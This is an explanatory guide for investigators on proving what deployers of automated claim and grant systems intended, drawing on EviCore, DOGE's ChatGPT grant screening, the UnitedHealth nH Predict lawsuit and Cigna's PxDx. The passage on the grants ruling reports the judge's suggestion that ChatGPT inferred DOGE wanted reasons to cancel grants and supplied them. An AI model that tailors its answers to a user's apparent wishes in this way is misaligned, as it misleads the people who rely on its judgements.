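Suppose a treatment costs a health insurer $1,000, and a patient who needs it but does not get it loses the equivalent of $9,000 in health and later care. Then *F* is 9,000, *A* is 1,000 and the threshold is 9,000 / 10,000, or 0.90. The insurer should refuse only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the claim is invalid.

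Now suppose the insurer counts only its own costs. A false denial costs it money only if the patient appeals. If 0.2 percent of patients appeal and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle, *F* is 0.002 × $500, or $1. The threshold falls to 1 / 1,001, or about 0.001, so the insurer refuses any claim with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being invalid.

Even $1 is too high, because the insurer also keeps the $1,000 whenever a wrongly denied patient does not appeal. Since 99.8 percent of these patients do not appeal, the insurer saves an average of $998 per wrongful denial if every appeal succeeds.

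| What the insurer counts | *F* | *A* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's loss | $9,000 | $1,000 | 0.90 |
| Its own cost of handling appeals | $1 | $1,000 | about 0.001 |
| Its own cost of appeals, less the payments it avoids | −$997 | $1,000 | None; refusing is always cheaper |

On these figures, false denials would start to cost the insurer money only if more than two-thirds of the affected patients appealed. Real insurers do not refuse every claim, because they must also consider regulators, lawsuits and customers who might leave. All of these raise *F*, and the investigator wants to know by how much.

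### Working backwards from a threshold

The same formula can be used to infer a deployer's priorities from its threshold *t*. If *t* = *F* / (*F* + *A*), then *F* / *A* = *t* / (1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.9 implies that the deployer treated a false denial as nine times as bad as a false approval. A threshold of 0.2 implies that it treated a false denial as a quarter as bad as a false approval. If an insurer uses a threshold of 0.2 and tells its members that their health comes first, it needs to explain the apparent inconsistency.

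This is evidence about what the deployer wanted, but not proof, because the calculation assumes that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that 20 percent of the claims with a score of 0.2 really are invalid. If the program is badly calibrated and 90 percent of them are invalid, a threshold of 0.2 would protect patients about as well as a threshold of 0.9 on a well-calibrated program. Calibration can also get worse over time even if nobody changes the system. Kleinberg and colleagues cite "zombie predictions", where an agency keeps using a program built on old data because it cannot afford to have the vendor update it.

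The person who chose the threshold may also have been mistaken. A manager who thinks any wrongly refused patient can get the decision reversed in a day will, in good faith, set *F* far too low. An investigator can check this by asking what the manager had been told about appeals and whether anyone had sent them the actual appeal rate.

The benefits office's score measures resemblance to past claims, not probability, so a threshold of 50 out of 100 doesn't show that the director weighted the two mistakes equally. Her test run is better evidence of how she weighted them. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 added refusals of 400 invalid claims and 900 valid ones, so only 31 percent of the 1,300 claims in that range were invalid. The change made sense only if 400 × *A* was greater than 900 × *F*, which means she weighted a false denial at less than 0.44 of a false approval.

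Counts of this kind do not depend on calibration, so an investigator should prefer them to the threshold wherever a test run exists. They reveal the director's priorities only if she saw them before she decided. If the analyst produced them a year later, they show how her decision harmed the claimants but are little evidence of what she wanted.

### A threshold that moves with the contract

EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, handles prior authorization for insurers that cover about 100 million Americans. A 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described how its algorithm estimates the chance that a request will be approved. The algorithm can approve a request by itself but cannot refuse one. It passes doubtful requests to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final refusal.

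Five former employees said the company could adjust how many requests went to review, using a setting some insiders called "the dial". In their example, reviewing every request with less than a 95 percent chance of approval produces more refusals than reviewing only those below 75 percent.

A company that wanted only to stop unnecessary procedures could have chosen the same 95 percent setting, so the setting alone does not suggest that EviCore wanted to refuse necessary care. A heart catheterisation costs around $3,500, so a 5 percent chance of properly refusing one is worth about $175. One former EviCore doctor said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. At that rate, if a doctor's time costs $300 an hour, each review costs at most $20.

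The reasons for changing it are better evidence of what the deployer wanted. According to former employees, EviCore sent more requests to review when it was not saving enough money to justify its contracts, sometimes without its clients' knowledge. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could ask EviCore to ease off, and it did. Neither reason is medical. An investigator could compare the date of each change with the dates of savings reports and contract renewals.

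Cigna, responding for EviCore, said that EviCore used algorithms only to speed up approvals and did not interpret its medical guidelines differently for different clients. It also said that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. Even if all of this is true, the former employees could also be right, because the dial controls which requests reach a reviewer, not which guidelines the reviewer applies. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that arbitrarily changing the amount of review did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by how some contracts paid EviCore.

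Under some contracts, EviCore receives a flat fee. Under others, known as risk contracts, it takes over responsibility for paying claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. Medicare's WISeR pilot also ties vendors' pay to savings. Such a contract shows that both parties were willing to reward savings, but savings can also come from refusing invalid claims. The investigator should therefore look for a term that penalizes false denials, such as a deduction for every refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. Its absence would suggest that nobody negotiating the contract was much concerned about them.

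Searching the contract and emails for the word "deny" may turn up little. A former EviCore sales executive said that insurers did not explicitly demand more denials but asked about "controlling the spend". Employees used phrases such as "inappropriate determinations", and a plan that sent more requests to review was called "high touch". An investigator could ask a former employee about such phrases before choosing search terms.

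EviCore can move the dial without telling clients, which also makes it harder to establish whose preference the setting reflects. An insurer might sincerely say it never knew. That would be harder to say if it had asked for a "high touch" plan, as a former employee said Aetna and Cigna both had. Aetna did not directly answer ProPublica's question about this, and Cigna did not respond to it.

### Overrides, staff targets and appeals

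A deployer can also build its preference into the work surrounding the software, without changing the software itself. An audit of the software would then find nothing wrong.

Rules for overriding the system deserve attention when they make one outcome easier than the other. If a caseworker at the benefits office can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a page of reasons to reverse it, most refusals will stand. A tight speed target produces more refusals if the program's refusal takes effect when a reviewer runs out of time, and more approvals if the default is approval. Staff targets are also an issue in the nH Predict lawsuit.

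Making appeals difficult is profitable because, as the threshold calculation showed, a false denial saves money as long as the patient accepts it. Barriers can also work earlier, when a doctor first asks for approval. A lawsuit accused Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, of setting its fax machines to receive only five to ten pages and then refusing longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled in 2022 for $13 million without admitting fault. A fax machine's settings would have been easy to check at the time but are probably impossible to check years later.

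People may also stop making requests. In Vermont's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes, requests for heart procedures that needed EviCore's approval fell by 38 percent in a little over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order fewer inappropriate procedures once they know the latest evidence. Doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company is so hard. The refusal rate can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out requests that were never made, but an investigator could check which kinds of request disappeared. If doctors had stopped making only the kinds that EviCore used to refuse for good reason, its explanation would be plausible. A similar fall in requests that it had nearly always approved would support the doctors' explanation.

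### Written instructions to a language model

A deployer that uses a language model often has to write down what it wants in ordinary words. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, chose most of them for their supposed links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). McMahon's (2026) ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes how the staff chose them.

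The agency's staff had already rated the grants and marked many as unrelated to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE then rechecked those grants by pasting a short description of each into ChatGPT and asking, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The instructions required an answer that began with yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

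With the words "at all" in the question, even the faintest connection justifies a yes. The question did not cover a project's scholarly value or main subject. ChatGPT flagged a museum of ornamental metalwork for "promoting understanding and inclusivity in the field". It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. In all, the government cancelled 1,057 grants that this process had linked to DEI.

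The government argued that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. The government could not point to any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and spared the grant. McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

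The administration had also said openly that it wanted to end DEI funding, and Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI". Few insurers will say so openly that they want to refuse valid claims. Probably nobody at DOGE specifically wanted to defund metalwork, and a vague question written in a hurry would explain that result just as well. But the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, warned Fox by email that some of the explanations showed no DEI component and that those grants should continue. Fox and a colleague rejected his advice, so they could not plausibly say after that that they hadn't noticed the errors.

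McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel and therefore supplied them. The ruling describes no test of this, but an investigator could run one by submitting the same descriptions with a neutral or opposite question and counting how many answers change. That requires the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn, so the investigator should ask for the saved answers and the model's exact name along with the instructions. If a deployer tried a narrower question, got fewer refusals and then broadened it, the earlier drafts would be evidence of what the deployer wanted, much like the benefits director's test run.

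### Whether algorithms make intent easier to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with the right rules in place, an algorithm should make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias can lie, and may not know why they preferred one candidate to another. They can say only that they were looking for "good workers". But a training algorithm cannot run until somebody specifies an outcome for it to predict, so the firm has to make at least that decision explicit.

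An investigator can also run experiments on a program that would be impossible on a manager. They can change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes, or feed the trainer invented data for which they already know the right answer. If they suspect hidden tampering, they can train a second screener using the firm's own target, inputs and data. If theirs is much more accurate, the firm either trained its own badly or tampered with it.

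A false explanation is also easier to expose. Suppose a firm chose punctuality as its target because it knew this would disadvantage women, and now says it values punctuality most. Years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared about punctuality before. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of contradiction a "smoking gun" that is much easier to obtain than a confession. The benefits director could face the same difficulty if she said she had lowered the threshold to fight fraud but every budget paper from that month discussed only the $5 million.

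In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley replies to the IBM slide by arguing more broadly that the point of accountability is to prevent harm, and that punishing people is a clumsy way to do it. A company can monitor a program constantly and rewrite it as soon as it misbehaves, which it could never do to an employee. A self-driving car that runs over a cat also carries its maker's brand, whereas a human driver can speed away. Masley accepts that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but thinks that dodging it this way is generally very hard.

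Masley's example favours his argument because the company loses from the failure and the public can see it. A refused claimant sees only their own letter, and the organisation that can inspect and correct the program may profit from its mistakes. The benefits director had all the access that Masley describes and used it to lower the threshold.

The argument of Kleinberg and colleagues also has limits as a guide to intent. Retraining can show that a firm departed from its stated target, but a firm that openly chose a profitable target would pass the test. A written objective leaves out the staff quota and the fax machine. Kleinberg and colleagues say that comparing a firm's choices with its competitors' would be suggestive but not sufficient proof of discrimination.

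Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends above all on access. They want the law to require firms to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to make it all available for examination. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Many firms do not keep all of this material, and vendors resist disclosing how a program works because the program is what they sell. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that compliance could be expensive, but note that after the 2008 financial crisis American law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

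The humanities grants support both the argument and its condition. The court had a spreadsheet with Fox's exact question and every answer. If he had read the descriptions himself, the court would have had to rely on his memory of more than a thousand private judgments. But the scholars who lost their grants obtained the spreadsheet only by suing, and McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he had not known anyone used ChatGPT.

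## Obtain the internal records: the UnitedHealth lawsuit

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict have a harder task than the scholars who lost their humanities grants. The government blamed ChatGPT for the grant decisions, but UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make decisions at all.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is before a federal court in Minnesota and has reached discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which a court can order each side to hand over documents and answer questions. The two sides have argued over most of the internal records that bear on a deployer's purpose, so their filings are a good guide to what an investigator can obtain and how to ask for it.

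### What nH Predict does

The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare. An older person who leaves hospital after a bad fall may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility before going home. Medicare covers such a stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a facility can provide, so the insurer must decide when each stay should end.

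nH Predict estimates how long the stay will last. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Past stays are its proxy for medical need, so if insurers cut some of them short, its estimates will be too short as well.

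The program was built by naviHealth, a Tennessee company that began managing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought the company the following year for $2.5 billion. Since then the vendor and the deployer have belonged to the same group, so UnitedHealth cannot easily blame an outside supplier.

### What the patients allege

The case takes its name from a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after about 19 days. The company accepts that he appealed and that it did not cover the care he received afterwards. The other patients tell similar stories, and most say they lost coverage sooner.

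The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of deliberately using nH Predict in place of doctors. They allege that the company knows most of its refusals are wrong and persists because only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. This is an allegation of intent, but the complaint's evidence for it is weak. The 0.2 percent figure comes from research on a different kind of insurance, the plans that Americans buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The alleged error rate of 90 percent is based on the share of appeals that succeed, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. UnitedHealth's own appeal figures, with proof of who read them, would be much better evidence.

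The most specific allegation is that UnitedHealth pressed staff to follow nH Predict's projections. In November 2023 the news organisation STAT reported that the company had set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the projected length. The patients also allege that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly ever act on their own judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could extend one person's stay but would have to shorten someone else's. Establishing which it was requires the company's performance records.

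UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation, but it does so by denying a whole paragraph of the complaint at once. That paragraph claims that the target existed, that the company meant it to limit staff discretion, and that the company punished people who missed it. The company may dispute all of these claims or only one. An investigator would learn more by asking narrower questions, such as whether naviHealth compared actual with projected stays when it assessed its staff in 2023, and how large a difference it allowed.

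### UnitedHealth's account

Since the patients sued, UnitedHealth Group has maintained that it did not use nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive this in 2023 and said the suit had "no merit". The company explains its position most fully in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, which it filed in February 2026 to resist disclosure.

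There it describes nH Predict as a planning aid. The program estimates the length of a patient's stay, how much function they will regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital. A nurse who expects a patient to leave on a certain date can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time.

About 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physiotherapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still meets Medicare's conditions, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed doctors. According to UnitedHealth, only these doctors can refuse care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

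However, the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. A review on day 12 can end a stay a week earlier than a review on day 19. The program could therefore work much like EviCore's dial and shorten stays even if no doctor ever saw its output. UnitedHealth adds that the coordinators use their clinical judgement to set the final schedule, and that Medicare law requires periodic assessments anyway.

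Coordinators also used to consult nH Predict for prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before care begins, but the company says they stopped in May 2023. STAT had published its first investigation of the program that March. The timing may be a coincidence, or the company may have been responding to new Medicare rules issued in April. An internal email announcing the change would probably include the reason.

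UnitedHealth is open about wanting to control costs. It points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would hold down spending, and that the federal Medicare agency describes such reviews as a way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". A memo predicting that nH Predict will save money would therefore fit both the company's account and the patients'. The investigator needs to know whether the company intended to save money by cutting days of care that patients did not need.

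Internal records can also clear a deployer. One of the patients, Frank Perry, alleged that UnitedHealth had refused to authorise his stay at a rehabilitation hospital. The company produced a naviHealth record showing that it had approved the request.

### Why the contract claims survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven original claims, including insurance bad faith and unjust enrichment, because the federal Medicare Act *pre-empts*, or displaces, state law on the matters it regulates. He did not accept that he could decide these claims by looking at the insurance agreement alone, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm AGG.

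Judge Tunheim let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth gives its members a document, the Evidence of Coverage, that sets out the terms of their plan. In it, the company promises that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make decisions about claims. Tunheim reasoned that a court could check whether the company had kept this promise without ruling on how much care Medicare owed anyone.

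The patients therefore need to show who decided, not that anyone meant harm. If nH Predict was in effect making the decisions, UnitedHealth broke its promise even if everyone who chose the program believed it would help patients. If UnitedHealth had instead told its doctors to refuse valid claims, and they had done so without consulting any software, it would have kept this promise, although its intent would have been much worse.

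This makes the case easier to win but less informative about intent, because it could end without any finding about what UnitedHealth wanted. It also limits which records the patients can demand, since a court orders disclosure only of material relevant to a claim. To obtain records of the company's motives, they have to argue that those records are evidence of who made the decisions.

### The order of 9 March 2026

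The patients made their first requests in May 2025. UnitedHealth initially produced only the files of the patients who had sued. It then asked the court to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in those patients' cases. Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge who handles disputes before trial, refused. In January 2026 the patients asked her to force the company to produce more, in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026).

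Elkins ruled on fourteen requests, grouped into seven categories, in her *Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. She granted four, granted nine in part or with changes, and refused one.

| Category | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Records about other kinds of facility, and about compliance with general medical standards |
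| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its makers designed it to supplant doctors, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and any savings the company projected on those claims | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
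| Investigations | Papers on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| AI Review Board | The board's reviews of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
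| People involved | Contact details for the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of the thousands of others who made such decisions |

*Post-acute care* is care that follows a hospital stay, and includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals as well as nursing facilities.

UnitedHealth wanted to exclude all documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, arguing that they could not show how it had used the program. Elkins disagreed, because the patients are entitled to find out whether the company changed its practices when the program arrived. She wrote that information from 2017 to 2019 "could constitute circumstantial evidence". An investigator should always ask for records from before the system went live, since a staff target introduced in the same month as the software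 is stronger evidence of what the deployer wanted than one that had existed for years.

Elkins's order does not separately address internal investigations of nH Predict. She refused to order production of investigations concerning "other" algorithms, but she ordered the company to produce all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, which ought to cover most of what an investigation of it would have generated. This is a good reason to make overlapping requests, one for a type of document and another for anything about the system.

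Going without the source code probably does the patients little harm in this case. The code might show how nH Predict weighs a patient's age, but it could not show whether a coordinator felt free to ignore the result. The missing code would matter much more if the patients were trying to prove that the program itself was biased, because Kleinberg and colleagues' retraining test requires the data and rules that Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold.

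### Which records bear on purpose

Four kinds of record in the order could help to establish what UnitedHealth wanted. Each could also support the company's account.

| Record | What it could show | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Development goals | naviHealth set out to shorten stays | It expected doctors to overrule the estimate whenever a patient needed longer |
| Savings forecast for the purchase | UnitedHealth counted on paying for fewer days of care | The forecast covered only days that patients did not need |
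| Staff targets and discipline | Coordinators had to follow the projections | The target was an average, or managers ignored it |
| AI Review Board papers | Senior people knew about wrongful refusals and left the program alone | The board saw only summaries, or ordered a correction |

The disciplinary records may be the strongest of these. If naviHealth punished a coordinator for extending a stay, and an appeal later showed that the patient had needed the extra days, the company would struggle to argue that the program only helped with planning. A savings forecast is more ambiguous unless it comes with an estimate of how many necessary days the company would stop paying for. The benefits director's test run was revealing because it showed both the savings and the false denials.

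When the patients asked for documents on staff performance, UnitedHealth agreed to produce them only for medical directors who handled nursing-facility claims. The company says these directors do not rely on nH Predict. The patients said that the coordinators are the program's main users and that the company evaluates them on how closely they follow it. Elkins ordered the company to produce the coordinators' documents too. An investigator who asks only about the official decision-makers could miss any pressure on the people who prepare cases for them.

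### How to justify a request

Elkins required the patients to show first that a record was relevant. UnitedHealth then had to show that the record was irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. The patients did best when they tied a record to the disputed decisions.

Elkins treated the patients' two requests about money differently. The patients wanted the papers on the purchase of naviHealth to learn why UnitedHealth bought it, what it hoped to gain and whether it planned to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth objected that seeking profit is normal business and does not amount to bad faith, but Elkins ordered it to produce any projections of savings on post-acute claims, which she called "directly relevant". The patients also asked for the revenue and profits of all the company's businesses, partly to show a motive for refusing claims. She refused because those figures had no bearing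 on the damages for breach of contract. An investigator should therefore begin with the decision in dispute and ask for records of what the deployer expected to make or save from it.

UnitedHealth also argued that the request about nH Predict's development rested on a "faulty premise" because, it said, the program does not decide coverage. The patients replied that a company cannot withhold the evidence needed to test an allegation just because it denies it. Elkins agreed that the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage should be settled later.

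A sworn statement is harder to overcome. UnitedHealth filed a declaration by Allysia Druga stating that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. The patients had no evidence against it, so Elkins refused their request for records about those facilities. A training slide or a former employee's account that contradicted the declaration might have changed the result, which is a reason to interview former staff before going to court.

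Deployers can often object that a broad request is too burdensome. UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had been involved in ending coverage, so Elkins ordered it to identify those who had worked on 300 patients' cases. Proposing a sample at the outset would make this objection less persuasive. Another way to reduce the burden is to ask for whatever the deployer has already given to a regulator, because it has already collected those documents and checked them for legal privilege. UnitedHealth objected to such "cloned" requests, and Elkins agreed that they can be too broad. She granted this one only for government investigations of AI in post-acute claims.

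### Asking for records without knowing what exists

The patients asked for documents from UnitedHealth's "Responsible AI Board", and the company answered that no such board existed. It later acknowledged having an "Artificial Intelligence Review Board". Its first answer may have been literally true, and whoever wrote it may not have known what the patients meant. The patients could have avoided the problem by asking for records of any group that reviews or approves the company's use of AI, whatever its name.

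Something similar happened when the patients asked who had trained the medical directors. UnitedHealth named four people, then six. The patients found two more through an independent source, and the company confirmed them. It later explained that it had listed only "key individuals" who trained staff on nursing-facility stays. The patients suspect concealment, although a narrow reading of the question would also explain the omissions. Investigators can check a deployer's list against a few names from a former employee or an old conference programme.

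The choice of *custodians*, the employees whose files a company searches, can matter as much as the wording of a request. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents (nearly 55,000 pages), partly from 16 custodians, including the medical directors who had decided the named patients' cases and people who trained the staff. These files should be useful for learning how doctors refuse claims, but they are much less likely to contain an executive's reasons for buying naviHealth or a manager's reasons for setting a target. Before agreeing to a list of custodians, an investigator should check that it includes somebody who chose the system, somebody who set the staff targets and somebody who received the savings reports.

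### Denial rates before and after nH Predict

Elkins cited *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority-party staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, as a reason to look at the years before nH Predict. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the report found that UnitedHealth refused 8.7 percent of post-acute claims in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022.

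We would expect a rise like this if nH Predict was causing refusals, but it could have other causes. naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have increased refusals without the program. It started work for UnitedHealth halfway through 2019, so the 2018 figure would be a better baseline.

The records that Elkins refused could have helped here. She accepted that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, so those hospitals are a natural comparison group. If coverage refusals rose much faster for nursing facilities than for rehabilitation hospitals, the program would be a likely cause. If they rose equally fast for both, the cause was probably a policy that covered all post-acute care. That would weaken the patients' claim that software replaced doctors, but it might be stronger evidence that the company wanted more refusals.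 The patients had sought these records mainly because their complaint also covered other facilities. An investigator might do better to ask for basic refusal figures for facilities where the system is not used, and explain that they are for comparison.

naviHealth also works for other insurers. In a parallel case in Kentucky, JoAnne Barrows and four others sued Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer. They allege in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care to elderly patients. Two deployers with the same program offer a second comparison. If staff had to follow the projections for one insurer's patients but not for the other's, the insurer's instructions would be a better explanation than the software.

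### What privilege and sealing keep hidden

Legal privilege allows a company to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. UnitedHealth warned that many of the papers on its purchase of naviHealth would be privileged because lawyers had been heavily involved. This is normal for a purchase of this size and isn't evidence of a cover-up, but it means that the frankest discussion of what the company hoped to gain may never be disclosed.

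Privilege protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. A savings forecast that an analyst wrote for the finance department does not become privileged when somebody later emails it to a lawyer. In federal court, a party that withholds a privileged document must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to challenge the decision. These descriptions usually include the date, author and recipients. If one showed that an executive was sent a 2021 memo about nH Predict's refusal rates, the executive would find it harder to claim that nobody had raised the subject, even though the memo's conclusions would remain undisclosed.

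Sealing keeps a court filing from the public, though usually not from the other side. Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, lists a joint motion on sealing in the UnitedHealth case in February 2026 and an order on sealing in July. Most documents that the parties exchange in discovery never reach the court file. A journalist may therefore be able to read a long argument about a record but not the record itself. From the argument, the journalist can still learn that the record exists, who holds it and what to call it in a request to a regulator.

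### Where the case stands

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply with the March order. In early April, Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) listed a response from the company as due on 29 April. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group told the court that discovery was still at an early stage. Neither side had yet questioned a witness to the facts under oath, so nobody had cross-examined Druga about her declaration. The parties had also not yet argued about class certification, the decision on whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

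In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the patients another month to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. As of October 2026, Georgetown Law's list showed no ruling on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

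Each year a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid to the federal Medicare agency with its projected costs per member. In March 2026 the patients also requested all of UnitedHealth's bids since 2017 and the data behind their projections for post-acute care. They explain in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they want to calculate how much members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review by doctors. UnitedHealth objected to the requests. It also argued that courts cannot second-guess rates a regulator has approved, and in September Elkins allowed it to add that defence.

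The bids could be useful evidence of intent as well as of damages, because an insurer makes its forecasts before it knows how the year will turn out. If UnitedHealth's bids assumed shorter nursing-facility stays once naviHealth took over, someone at the company expected the change and put a value on it. The working papers might show whether that person thought patients would recover faster, go home with more support or lose care they still needed.

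## Check whether the human reviewer decided anything

UnitedHealth says that its medical directors, not nH Predict, refuse care. Other deployers give similar answers, which are often literally true because a person's name appears on every refusal. An investigator needs to find out whether that person could have decided differently and how often they did. Five measures help with this, and there is evidence for most of them in computer logs or staff files.

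| Measure | What to ask for | Sign that the reviewer decided little | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Log of when the reviewer opened and closed each case | A few seconds, however complicated the case | The cases are simple, or a colleague has already read the file |
| Rate of disagreement | Recommendations reversed, by reviewer and month | Almost none, although many appeals succeed | The system is usually right, and only unusual cases go to appeal |
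| Information on the screen | A demonstration using a past case | The screen shows the recommendation but not the file | The decision depends on one or two facts that the screen does show |
| Penalties for disagreeing | Targets, appraisals, extra forms | Reversing a refusal takes longer or hurts the reviewer's record | The same rules apply to approvals |
| Power to change the result | Procedure manual, system permissions | The reviewer can only comment or refer the case to a manager | A more senior specialist takes the hard cases and often reverses them |

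To interpret the rate of disagreement, the investigator needs to know how often the system is wrong. With a threshold of 80, the benefits office's program refuses 700 claims, of which 200 are valid, so a perfect reviewer would reverse 29 percent of its refusals. With a threshold of 50, it refuses 2,000 claims, of which 1,100 are valid, so a perfect reviewer would reverse 55 percent. Real caseworkers will miss some valid claims, but if they reversed 3 percent of refusals both before and after the threshold changed, they were hardly responding to the claims at all. A regulator with access to the office could also add 50 valid claims marked for refusal to the queue without telling the caseworkers, and count how many they approve.

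A good result on one check does not make up for a bad result on another. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on each file still decides nothing if only a manager can reverse a refusal.

### How Cigna's PxDx worked

Cigna has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described it from internal documents and interviews with former staff. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had brought in to find savings, developed it with his team. Refusing a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse had to screen it and a doctor had to review it. For a cheap test, Cigna spent less by simply paying. PxDx made refusals cheap:

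1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. When a doctor billed for a listed test, the software compared the diagnosis code on the bill with the list.
3. If the codes matched, the software approved the payment automatically.
4. If they did not match, the claim joined a queue for one of Cigna's medical directors.
5. The medical director signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files, according to former staff. A doctor who used to work there said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

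Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor cited his records and still got it wrong, so a slower review is not necessarily better.

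### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) answered in a July press release that PxDx is simple software that speeds up payments to doctors and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings. The review takes place after patients have had the treatment, and a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them if Cigna refuses to pay. Cigna added on its website that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse. It said the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to Cigna.

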